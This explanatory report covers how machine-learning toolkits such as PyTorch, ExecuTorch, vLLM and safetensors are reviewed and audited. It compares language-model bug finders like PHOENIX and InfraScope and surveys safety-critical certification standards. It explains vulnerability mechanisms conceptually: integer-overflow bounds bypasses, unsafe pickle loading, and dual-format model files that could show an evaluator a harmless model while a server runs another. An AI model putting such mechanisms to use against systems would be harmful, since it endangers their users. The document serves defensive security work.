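Assertions would be easier to adopt and can make some silent defects visible. For example, a scoring program could check that predictions and labels have the same shape before comparing them, which would prevent broadcasting errors. A failed assertion stops the program, which is safe for a scoring program and was usually safe for the rover, but a toolkit's developers can't assume that stopping is safe in a moving car.

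## Reviewing machine-learning code with auditors, test tools and AI models

A reviewer of an AI toolkit has to check several things that rarely matter in other software. A tensor's shape and number type must stay consistent as it passes from Python to C++ to a graphics processor, and a model should give nearly the same results on different processors.

A formula can also be correct on paper and fail in a computer. Many models turn scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The largest number in standard 16-bit floating-point arithmetic is 65,504, so e¹¹ (about 59,874) fits, but the computer treats e¹² (about 162,755) as infinity. Subtracting the highest score from all the scores first avoids this problem without changing the probabilities, but both versions look right to a reader who doesn't know about the limit.

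Randomness causes other mistakes. Programs often load training images in several processes at once, and each process crops or rotates its images at random. If all the processes start from the same seed (the number from which a computer generates its random numbers), they make the same changes, and the training images vary less than the developers think.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. For example, if a program splits brain scans into training and test sets slice by slice, neighbouring slices of one patient's brain can end up in both sets. The model can then score well by recognising the patient.

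### A checklist

Each question below could have led a reviewer to a defect that people later found. Some of the defects were in ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) audited ExecuTorch in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes the defect in vLLM.

| Question | Defect it could have caught |
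|---|---|
| Does the low-level code enforce every rule on shape and type in the documentation? | PyTorch's EmbeddingBag accepted forbidden inputs |
| Does each size calculation include every dimension and the right number of bytes per value? | PyTorch's AvgPool3d left out the depth; ExecuTorch assumed a fixed number of bytes when copying tensors on NVIDIA processors |
| Can a size or position become too large for its variable? | vLLM could give one user part of another user's answer |
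| Does the code check that something exists before reading it? | PyTorch's error handling for Apple processors read a list of messages before checking that there was one |
| Is an average still right when the pieces differ in size? | Transformers miscalculated the loss in gradient accumulation |
| Do all parts of the software use the same numerical precision? | Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning code failed to train a model |
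| Is randomness off during testing? | Dropout stayed on in one module |
| Do compiled and exported models match the original? | Exported YOLOv7 models could behave differently |
| Do all processors treat bad input in the same way? | PyTorch's NLLLoss gave an error on one and "not a number" on another |

A reviewer should also ask whether training and test data stay apart, although none of these defects was a leak of that kind.

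The most widespread problem in ExecuTorch was integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for its variable. Before the program reads part of a file, it checks that the starting position plus the length does not exceed the file's size. Suppose a variable can hold numbers only up to 255 and the file has 200 bytes. A malicious file specifies a read of 10 bytes from position 250. The sum is 260, which wraps round to 4. Since 4 is less than 200, the check passes, and the program reads memory outside the file. Real variables hold much larger numbers, but an attacker who writes the file can choose values large enough to overflow them.

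YOLOv7 is a program that detects objects in images. In *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*, Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) found that the program misused tracing, one of PyTorch's ways to export a model. In tracing, PyTorch runs the model once on an example input and records the operations. If the code takes different paths for different inputs, the recording includes only the path taken for that example.

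### What auditors found

The security company Trail of Bits carried out both of these audits, as well as an earlier one of the safetensors library.

| Audit | Person-weeks | High | Medium | Low | Other | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors, 2023 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 of 10 |
| YOLOv7, 2023 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | No follow-up in the report |
| ExecuTorch, 2026 | 9 | 8 | 14 | 19 | 1 | 37 of 42, and 3 in part |

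Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the safetensors audit. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the results allowed them to move towards making safetensors the default format for saved models. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists nine of its ten findings as resolved, but for three of those, Hugging Face improved the documentation or added a warning instead of changing what the library does. It also fixed the tenth, which concerned empty tensors, but reversed the fix because PyTorch and other libraries produce files that contain them.

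*Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) describes Trail of Bits' audit of YOLOv7. Crighton and colleagues spent half their time working out who might attack it and how. They concluded that the code was unsuitable for uses that are security-critical or need high availability, such as autonomous vehicles, partly because it had no automated tests. They credited one of the 12 findings to the company's own search rules for misuse of PyTorch and similar frameworks. They did not have time to compare the models with the academic papers that define them, so they could easily have missed silent defects in the models.

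ExecuTorch's auditors used several tools, but much still depended on people. Fuzzing exposed 23 of the 42 problems but only two of the eight rated high. The auditors credit one of the other six to a rule they wrote during the audit for Semgrep, a code search tool. They credit no tool with the remaining five, so they probably found those by reading the code. Semgrep's ready-made rules found nothing. After seeing which mistakes ExecuTorch's developers tended to make, the auditors wrote five rules of their own, which found 26 more instances.

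The ExecuTorch team resolved 37 of the 42 problems (88%) within about ten weeks of receiving the draft report. By comparison, about half of the AI vulnerabilities reported through Huntr were fixed. The team resolved seven of the eight high-severity problems and partly resolved the eighth by switching off the risky feature in the open-source version, though it still used the feature internally. It also added a step that checks a whole model file before running it.

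Even so, the auditors were "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered". They advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources until the checks had improved significantly. They had not examined in depth the code for chips from several makers, including Qualcomm and Samsung, or checked every operation for correct results.

Maintainers may respond less readily to an audit they did not arrange. The security company Cyera reviewed llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, and found ten vulnerabilities. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports that the company could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers. On 1 June 2026, five of the ten were still unfixed, including two in the server, so Cyera published its own patches.

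Audits of serving engines are otherwise rare. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, Derek offered the vLLM project a free audit on behalf of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which also arranged the ExecuTorch audit.

The fund supported a much shallower review of 25 AI projects in late 2024 and early 2025, including Transformers, llama.cpp and Ollama. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, spent four hours reading each project's code and found ten AI-specific flaws in total, such as prompt injection. The fuzzing they set up for one project has since exposed nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

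They also surveyed the projects' habits. Nineteen of the 25 used no automated tool to search their source code for security flaws, and none consistently had two maintainers approve each change. Twelve had no CVE records from the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski saw no sign that anyone had done security work on those 12, so the lack of records probably means only that nobody had looked for flaws.

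### Removing a kind of flaw

Auditors find individual flaws, but a change of design can make a whole kind of flaw impossible. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the tensors' values. The loader only has to copy those values into memory, and never runs instructions from the file.

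PyTorch's restricted loader, by contrast, still reads pickle files, and people have twice found a way past it. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) includes one of those flaws, because vLLM is a serving engine that uses PyTorch's loader. vLLM's developers also made their own mistake with the loader. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), vLLM loaded embeddings that users sent instead of text without checking them properly, so a user could crash the server and possibly run code on it. Reviewers have to find every place where a program calls such a loader, and look again whenever the code changes.

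In the model of remaining defects, a safer design lowers the number of new defects each year. If 5 of the 20 new defects a year come from unsafe loading, a format that prevents them would eventually cut the number of remaining defects from 111 to 83, even if nobody searched harder.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust normally stop a program that tries to read or write outside its own memory. Hugging Face wrote the core of safetensors in Rust. Of the 15 remedies that Lbath and colleagues graded, only memory-safe languages have strong evidence. Memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. An increase in other kinds of flaw would also lower that share, but it is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop. Cygan and colleagues recommend a memory-safe language for the next generation of ExecuTorch.

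Some problems remain even with a safer file format. A program that converts old PyTorch files to safetensors has to open the old file first, and Dahlgren and colleagues warned that this could run malicious code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message. The safetensors library also accepts "not a number" and infinity as values, so a safetensors file can contain a broken model.

The most worrying finding was that a file could be valid in two formats at once. The library originally ignored any data after the last tensor, so an attacker could add a second model in another format. Two programs could then load different models from the same file, so an evaluator might test a harmless model while a server ran a dangerous one. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end.

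### Tests without a known answer

When the right answer isn't known, a test needs another way to recognise a wrong one. One way is to compare the results of two processors, but developers then have to decide how large a difference to accept. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050. A processor that adds 1 to 2,048 twice gets 2,048, because each sum is rounded back down, while a processor that adds the two ones first gets 2,050. A strict comparison would report this difference as a bug even though neither processor is faulty, but a comparison loose enough to accept it could miss a real error of the same size.

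Another method uses a relation that must hold whatever the right answer is. The safetensors auditors generated random arrays, saved them, loaded them again and checked that nothing had changed. For gradients, a developer can change an input slightly in both directions and measure how the output responds. The gradient of x³ at x = 2 is 12, and a small step of 0.01 each way gives

(2.01³ − 1.99³) / 0.02 ≈ 12.0001.

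The test would fail if the code returned 3 instead of 12. Such a test could have exposed the AvgPool3d error, but only with the right data, because the missing depth made no difference to the first scan in a batch or to any scan whose output was one layer deep.

Fuzzers for AI frameworks automatically search for inputs that trigger bugs. TitanFuzz uses a language model to write short programs that call PyTorch's functions with varied inputs. WhiteFox has a model read the compiler's source code and then write programs to trigger particular optimisations. Yang and colleagues ran both on PyTorch with the same language model, GPT-5.4. TitanFuzz found 12 bugs and WhiteFox found 15, including seven that both tools found.

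The fish-counting method uses that overlap to estimate a total of 12 × 15 / 7 ≈ 26 bugs. The two fuzzers had found 20, so about six would remain. But Yang and colleagues' own tool, PHOENIX, found 30 others. Both fuzzers detect a bug only when it causes a visible failure, such as a crash or a wrong number, so their overlap is little help in estimating how many bugs cause neither.

### How PHOENIX reads PyTorch

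PHOENIX looks for places where one layer of PyTorch relies on a rule that another layer breaks. It never runs the code it examines. One of the bugs it found was in code that lets several processors signal to each other through a shared block of memory. It works in four steps:

1. **Collecting patterns.** Yang and colleagues chose 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 entries from the CWE catalogue. A language model summarises the mistake behind each one, making the specific fixes more general and the general catalogue entries more specific to AI frameworks.
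2. **Retrieving code.** For each pattern, the model names one function or other item to search for, and PHOENIX retrieves the matching code. If three attempts find nothing, it gives up on that pattern instead of letting the model guess.
3. **Describing what passes between layers.** The model writes a structured record of where a tensor or other data comes from, where it goes, and which properties must survive the journey, with the code attached. In the signalling code, the number of channels must match the size of the shared memory.
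4. **Judging.** The model checks whether the code preserves those properties and reports either a bug or "No bug".

The code should have calculated the number of channels as the memory size divided by (4 × the number of processes), but the developers had left out the brackets. With 2,048 bytes and eight processes, the correct result is 2,048 / (4 × 8) = 64. The code instead calculated 2,048 / 4 × 8 = 4,096, so it could accept channel numbers far beyond the end of the memory. A fuzzer would have needed several connected graphics processors to trigger this bug.

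PHOENIX repeated the process ten times for each of the 56 patterns. Yang and colleagues compared its alarms with those from two conventional tools that also analyze code without running it.

| Tool | Alarms | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX | 36 | 31 | 14% |
| Bandit, for Python | 172 | 1 | 99% |
| Clang Static Analyzer, for C++ and CUDA | 218 | 0 | 100% |

If each alarm took 15 minutes to check, checking the two conventional tools' alarms would have taken almost 100 hours and found one bug, while checking PHOENIX's would have taken nine hours and found 31. The researchers decided which alarms were real. If we count only the 26 bugs that PyTorch's maintainers had confirmed, 72% of PHOENIX's alarms were correct, still a far higher share than for the conventional tools.

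The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without retrieved code, the model reported connections that did not exist, and 60% of its alarms were false. It found only eight bugs without the CWE entries, compared with 23 without the past fixes, so general descriptions of weaknesses apparently helped more than examples from PyTorch itself. Braz and colleagues also found that people caught far more security flaws when told to look for them, so both human and AI reviewers seem to benefit from knowing what to look for.

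PHOENIX missed 19 of the 20 bugs that the fuzzers found, so it cannot replace those tools. The 31 bugs include faulty diagnostic information and inefficient code. Yang and colleagues don't rate the bugs' severity, so it is unclear how many were critical.

### Searching for repeats of known flaws

PHOENIX starts from patterns, but a search can also start from one known flaw, which can help find places that earlier fixes missed. vLLM's developers had published three advisories about unsafe fetching of images and other media, and had strengthened the code responsible. According to GitLab, another route through the program still lacked the same checks.

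Dong and colleagues built a tool called InfraScope to find such repeats, including ones in other projects. They surveyed 688 repositories of AI infrastructure but searched for repeats in only 20 of them and, separately, in OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. The tool first summarises how an attack on the known flaw works. It then ranks other projects by how similar their functions are and inspects the parts most likely to contain the same mistake. Finally, it tries to demonstrate each suspected flaw on an isolated copy of the program.

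The search began from eight published flaws. Dong and colleagues compared InfraScope with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the alarms from a conventional scanner. They pooled the results and checked by hand which reported flaws were real. In the table, a tool "missed" a flaw if it did not find it but at least one of the other tools did.

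| Tool | Real flaws | False alarms | Missed | Text processed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 |

InfraScope found almost as many flaws as Claude Code with far fewer false alarms, but each missed nearly two thirds of the known flaws. Many of InfraScope's misses were in GPT-SoVITS, a voice-generation program, where it reached its three-round limit before getting to the relevant files. When the researchers allowed more rounds, it found those flaws after the eighth, at about three times the cost.

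The flaw in LLaMA-Factory recurred most often, appearing also in BentoML, Megatron-Bridge and ms-swift. The researchers report more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those in OpenClaw. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them by the time of the study, and four had CVE numbers.

InfraScope raised several false alarms by flagging intended features as flaws, such as a notebook that runs whatever code its authorised user types. InfraScope's underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2, is now about a year old. A newer model might read more of the code before stopping, but it would still need information about whom the developers expect to trust.

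### AI models as everyday reviewers

Recent AI models are often right when they report a vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues collected these results, in which outsiders checked most of the reports:

| System | Date | Reports judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW | June 2025 | 72% of 886 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial tool | 2026 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with published search software | October 2026 | 94.5% |

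These are some of the best results, not typical ones, and they measure only the share of the systems' reports that were correct. A system that finds ten of 100 vulnerabilities and reports nothing else would score 100%. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these systems missed, because nobody has a complete list for real software.

They were also searching for vulnerabilities, not reviewing every proposed change. An everyday reviewer of PyTorch would have to notice a wrong gradient or a missing check too. PHOENIX shows that a language model can do this when a carefully built system gives it the right code and tells it what to look for, but not that a model would do as well if a developer just asked it to review a change.

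There is less evidence about the patches that AI models write. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that finds and repairs flaws for the company's partners, later had to withdraw 0.53% of its fixes. That figure includes only mistakes that someone noticed, and a patch that stopped a crash but slightly changed a gradient might stay in place unnoticed for years.

A second AI model can check the first one's patches. In one test on real vulnerabilities, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on about 85% of the fixes. Suppose an AI model writes 100 patches, 20 of them wrong, and the judge is right 85% of the time on both good and bad patches. The judge would accept 68 good patches and 3 bad ones, so about 4% of the accepted patches would be wrong. It would also reject 12 good patches.

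The result is worse if the judge makes the same mistakes as the author. If the judge recognises only half of the bad patches, it accepts the other 10 along with the 68 good ones, and 13% of the accepted patches are wrong.

Similar models do seem to share mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models wrote three versions of each program, so that one version's errors would not matter if the other two were right. The three versions achieved only 0.43 of the benefit expected from independent versions. If each version failed on 10% of inputs and the failures were independent, at least two of the three would fail together on 2.8%, an improvement of 7.2 percentage points. With 0.43 of that improvement, the failure rate would be about 6.9%.

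The benchmark tested programs, not reviews, but a model that misunderstands how to average a loss could easily approve the same mistake in someone else's code. Using a model from another company may help a little. A test that splits the same batch in two different ways and compares the losses would probably help more, because it does not depend on anyone's understanding of the code.

Lbath and colleagues report that three software vendors shipped many times more fixes than before after scanning their own code with AI, whereas outside maintainers fixed few of the reports that arrived in bulk. They infer that AI searches help most where the people who run them can also make the repairs, though they call this a deduction. The vendors counted the fixes they shipped, not the vulnerabilities that remained.

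InfraScope's false alarms suggest another advantage for owners. PyTorch's maintainers know which features run code on purpose and which inputs they expect users to trust, so they could dismiss such alarms quickly or tell the tool about them in advance. They could also scan each change before merging it, while its author still remembers how it works. But 19 of the 25 projects that Korczynski and Korczynski examined did not even run a conventional scanner, and many maintainers would need money or staff to act on a better one's findings.

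## What safety-critical use requires of an AI toolkit

Bug bounties, code reviews and audits all produce a list of defects. Even a short list doesn't show how often the remaining defects will make the software fail, which is what matters when a failure could kill someone. Finding few defects after many people have searched the code is therefore not enough to meet safety standards, which require more evidence when a failure could do more harm.

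### How long testing would take

Suppose software fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour of use. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ that makes this probability 5%, because a failure-free run would be very unlikely at any higher rate. This gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a tester can conclude only that the software probably fails less than three times per thousand hours. To show that it fails less than once in ten million hours, the tester needs 30 million failure-free hours. That is about 3,400 years of continuous running for one unit, or 3.4 years for a thousand units.

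Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the term "ultrareliability" for anything better than one failure in ten million hours. Their main example is stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Such strict targets are reasonable because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

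Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs from a program, one by one, cut its chance of failure on any given input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the flight target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

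Hours spent searching for bugs also differ from hours of normal use. If all 3,186 people who registered for the Swiss voting test had worked day and night for all 28 days, they would have searched for 2.1 million hours, a fourteenth of the 30 million the tester needs. But attackers choose unusual inputs, so even 30 million hours of attacks would not show how often the software fails in normal use. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate. The available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

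The calculation so far ignores the tester's prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a tester starts with no relevant knowledge and sees no failure in t hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is t / (t + t), or 50%. A good record on earlier projects gives only limited assurance. If a company's method has worked on all n projects so far, the chance that it works on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure.

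Slow systems, including some medical devices, are an exception. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't get far ahead of real time. Suppose instead that a hospital program analyses four scans an hour. Ten million hours of use is 40 million scans, so the tester needs 120 million scans without a failure. At one second per scan, 100 processors could run them in two weeks. The difficulty is finding 120 million realistic scans and knowing the right answer for each. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers had made long tests cheaper, so doubts about the test equipment and the expected answers now limit what a test can prove.

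### What the standards require instead

Since nobody can test most critical software for long enough to show that it is safe, the standards mainly prescribe how to develop and check it. The amount of work depends on an integrity level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do. In DO-178C, the levels run from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

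The standard requires independence for 30 of the level A objectives, meaning that someone other than the developer must do the checking. Code review in an open-source project partly provides this independence, although the reviewer doesn't usually check the code against written requirements.

Traceability links every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, which can reveal requirements that no code fulfils. For example, anyone who had tried to trace the documented rule about offsets in PyTorch's EmbeddingBag would have found no C++ code that implemented it.

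Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose a program loads a model if `file_ok and (gpu_ready or cpu_allowed)`. There are three main measures:

- **Statement coverage** requires the tests to run every line, so one test in which the model loads may be enough.
- **Decision coverage** also requires a test in which the model does not load.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough.

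DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, decision coverage at level B and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A. Coverage can't reveal a missing check, because there is no code to run, so developers also need to trace requirements to the code.

The main standards differ most in how they treat software that the product's own team did not write:

| | ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | DO-178C (aircraft) | IEC 62304 (medical devices) |
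|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity levels, from least to most harm | A to D | E to A | A to C |
| Existing software | The team qualifies the component by specifying what it must do and showing that it does so, including when something goes wrong | The team meets the objectives for new software or fills the gaps with other evidence, such as service history | The team lists the exact version, states what it must do and what it needs to run, and evaluates its known defects |
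| Development tools | The team qualifies a tool if its errors could slip through unnoticed | The team qualifies a tool, under a companion standard called DO-330, if it replaces a check and nobody verifies its output | No separate scheme for qualifying tools |

PyTorch and MONAI count as "software of unknown provenance" under IEC 62304. An open-source toolkit fits this standard more easily than the other two, but the standard depends heavily on the toolkit's published list of defects. For example, a manufacturer that believed MONAI's first advisory would have recorded version 1.5.2 as fixed.

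ISO 26262 allows a good service record as evidence in some cases. At its highest level, a component needs about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident to support a rate below one per billion hours. It would need about 3 billion if the standard required 95% confidence instead of 70%. A million cars driven for an hour a day would reach 1.2 billion hours in a little over three years. But the hours count only if the component and its use have barely changed. PyTorch's hours in data centres are weak evidence of how it would behave in a car, and a new release would restart the count.

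Evidence that the prescribed practices work is limited. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that users of IEC 61508, a general safety standard, still had not agreed on how reliable software becomes when its developers follow the recommended practices. Some engineers refuse to assign probabilities to failures caused by design mistakes. Others argue that since nobody can prove that software will fail no more than once per billion hours, the standards are right not to ask for proof. Littlewood and Strigini answer that people who choose between methods are already making a judgement about probability, so they should state it openly. Following the standards gives a stronger basis for confidence than a bug count, but it doesn't guarantee a failure rate.

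### New standards for machine learning

Some of these requirements lose their meaning when a program learns its behaviour from data. Engineers can't trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that structural coverage also becomes almost useless, because one test can exercise the whole network.

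In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adds to ISO 26262 and covers an AI system's safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring on the road. One clause deals with confidence in the frameworks developers use to build models, so a carmaker that trains with PyTorch would have to consider what a defect in PyTorch could do. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but with less agreement among its members.

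Aviation doesn't yet have an equivalent. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a document called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they were aiming for June 2026 as of August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

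According to the slides, the first edition will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The level C limit would exclude software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The edition also leaves out information security, so a malicious model file would fall outside its scope, though a separate EUROCAE report on security is due on the same day.

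Aviation regulators are already acting without the document. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, won't initially accept machine learning in components at levels A and B. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency is now moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration prefers to learn from individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network is safe enough to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

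### Training in the open toolkit, running in a small one

None of this requires anyone to certify PyTorch. Developers can train a model in PyTorch, freeze its weights, and run it in the product with much smaller software called an inference runtime. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the approach that EASA prefers:

1. The developers identify the training software and record how they produced the model. They have to qualify that software only if they rely on it as evidence that the model is safe.
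2. They freeze the model and convert it to a form that the aircraft's computer can run.
3. They show that the conversion did not make the model worse.
4. They test the model on separate data that represent real operating conditions.
5. If they later change the runtime or the computer, they work out which checks to repeat.

Several tools cover parts of this route. NVIDIA's TensorRT, which speeds up trained models, can restrict a model to the operations that its safety runtime supports, an option NVIDIA offers only for its vehicle products. Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and their partners built ACETONE, which turns a trained network into plain C code. The code runs in a fixed order, so engineers can calculate the longest it could take.

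A generator like ACETONE moves some of the risk into another tool. If a team uses its output in level A flight software without checking it, DO-330 requires the most rigorous level of tool qualification. The team can instead check the generated code, which is practical when the code is short and regular.

Two programs can also interpret the same model file differently. ONNX, a common format for moving models between toolkits, describes operations such as averaging and multiplication, but parts of its documentation are ambiguous. A working group that includes engineers from Airbus is writing a safety-related profile of ONNX, with a limited set of operations and exact definitions. Reviewers could then check code against these definitions.

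The smaller codebase takes far less time to review. At the rate Fagan recommended for systems software, inspecting 20,000 lines of C takes about 1,500 hours, or a little under one person-year, compared with about 100 person-years for PyTorch.

### How a training defect can still cause harm

A small runtime uses whatever weights the training software produced. If a gradient error made those weights slightly wrong, even a runtime with no bugs will compute with them. Step 4 is the main protection, and it works well against a defect that makes the model worse for everyone.

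It works poorly against a defect that affects a small group. Suppose a model should find 95% of tumours, and a training defect lowers that to 60% for a rare type that makes up 1% of cases. The overall rate becomes

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 60% = 94.65%.

In a test with 1,000 tumours, the model would find about 946 or 947 instead of 950. Chance alone often causes a larger difference. The test would include only about ten of the rare tumours, and the model would find about six of them. A team that reported results for each type might notice the problem, but with ten cases it could not be sure.

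Tests can also miss a defect in the code that prepares their data. If the same faulty PyTorch or MONAI function prepares both the training and test scans, the model may score well in the laboratory but badly in a hospital where the runtime uses its own version of that function. Testing the finished device, from the scanner's original files to the final result, would catch this. A malicious file that runs code on the training computer is more dangerous than an accidental error, because the attacker could change the weights, the test data or the recorded results.

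### A worked assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A hypothetical device outlines tumours on CT scans for radiotherapy. A wrong outline could direct radiation at healthy tissue, so the software belongs to class C, the highest safety class in IEC 62304. The manufacturer trains the model with PyTorch and MONAI and runs it with a 20,000-line inference library written in C. A clinician checks each outline before treatment.

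| Claim | Best evidence | What a bounty adds | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation gives the right answer, within a stated tolerance | Review against exact definitions; tests against a second implementation | Little, unless it pays for wrong results | Errors in the definitions, and mistakes that both implementations share |
| No scan or model file can make the library use memory outside its own | Formal proof; fuzzing | Attacks that test the proof's assumptions | The compiler, the drivers and the processor |
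| The converted model behaves like the trained one | Comparison of their outputs on thousands of scans | Almost nothing | Rare scans, and errors already present in training |
| The model is accurate enough for the patients it will serve | Tests on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data | Nothing | Rare tumours, new scanners and later changes in practice |
| Wrong outlines rarely reach a patient | Runtime monitoring; trials with clinicians | Little | Plausible errors that the monitor and the clinician both miss |
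| The manufacturer hears about new defects and fixes them in time | Named staff, a budget and rehearsed updates | A way for outsiders to report flaws | Silent defects that nobody reports |

Formal proof is strongest for the claim about memory. A tensor's values are stored one after another. In a batch of N scans with depth D, height H and width W, the value with coordinates n, d, h and w (all counted from 0) is at position

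((n × D + d) × H + h) × W + w.

The largest valid coordinates are N − 1, D − 1, H − 1 and W − 1. The formula maps them to N × D × H × W − 1, the last position in the tensor, so no valid coordinates can lead outside it, whatever its size. This also assumes that the numbers fit in their variables. That assumption failed in ExecuTorch, so a verification tool has to check it too.

A proof covers only the property it states. PyTorch's AvgPool3d code left out the depth when computing a position in a tensor. The result was wrong but still inside the tensor's memory, so a proof of memory safety would have succeeded. To catch this error, someone would have had to specify the correct position and try to prove that the code uses it.

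Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof can contain mistakes and describes a model of the product rather than the product itself. In 2011 they noted that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Researchers can also prove limits on a neural network's output. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest result is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and the highest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8, so the result is above 1 for every allowed input, including those nobody tested. A program that calculates such ranges through every layer can sometimes prove that small changes to an image won't alter the network's answer. It can't prove that an outline is medically correct, because nobody has a formula for that. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports inputs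 that broke such guarantees because the proofs had ignored the rounding that real computers do.

Runtime monitoring is the most promising way to meet a strict failure-rate target. The device could run a scan with a known answer each morning, reject outlines of impossible size, and stop if a calculation returns "not a number". Suppose the library produces a dangerous outline less than once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor and clinician together miss fewer than 1% of these. If the chance of a miss doesn't depend on the kind of failure, fewer than one dangerous outline in ten million hours goes undetected.

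The manufacturer could test both parts in far less than 3,400 years. By the 3/n rule, the library would have to run for 300,000 hours without failure, which 100 devices would complete in about four months. The monitor and clinician would have to catch 300 dangerous results in a row.

But the two parts may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are difficult in themselves, so separate systems tend to fail on the same ones. A tired clinician may also miss a faint tumour that confuses the model. The manufacturer would have to plant most of the 300 wrong outlines, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

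Of the claims in the case, a bounty contributes most to the one about memory and the last one, because outsiders keep looking for flaws after the audit ends. A bounty that receives no reports is at most weak evidence for either claim.

### Who hears about new defects

A car may stay on the road for 15 years, and hospitals also keep equipment for a long time, while PyTorch releases several versions a year. After the product is released, someone has to read new reports about the exact version it uses, decide whether each defect matters and produce a fix. Under IEC 62304, this is the manufacturer's job. Monitoring CVE records alone isn't enough, because silent defects rarely get a CVE record and many of the AI vulnerabilities reported through Huntr were missing from the main US database.

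Fixes also spread slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite research finding that companies sometimes take over half a year to install a client-software patch on 90% of their machines. They also cite a study that found attackers had used unknown flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Safety-critical products may take longer to patch, since the manufacturer has to check that a fix hasn't introduced a new hazard.

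The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for some of this work. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the timetable:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
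| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
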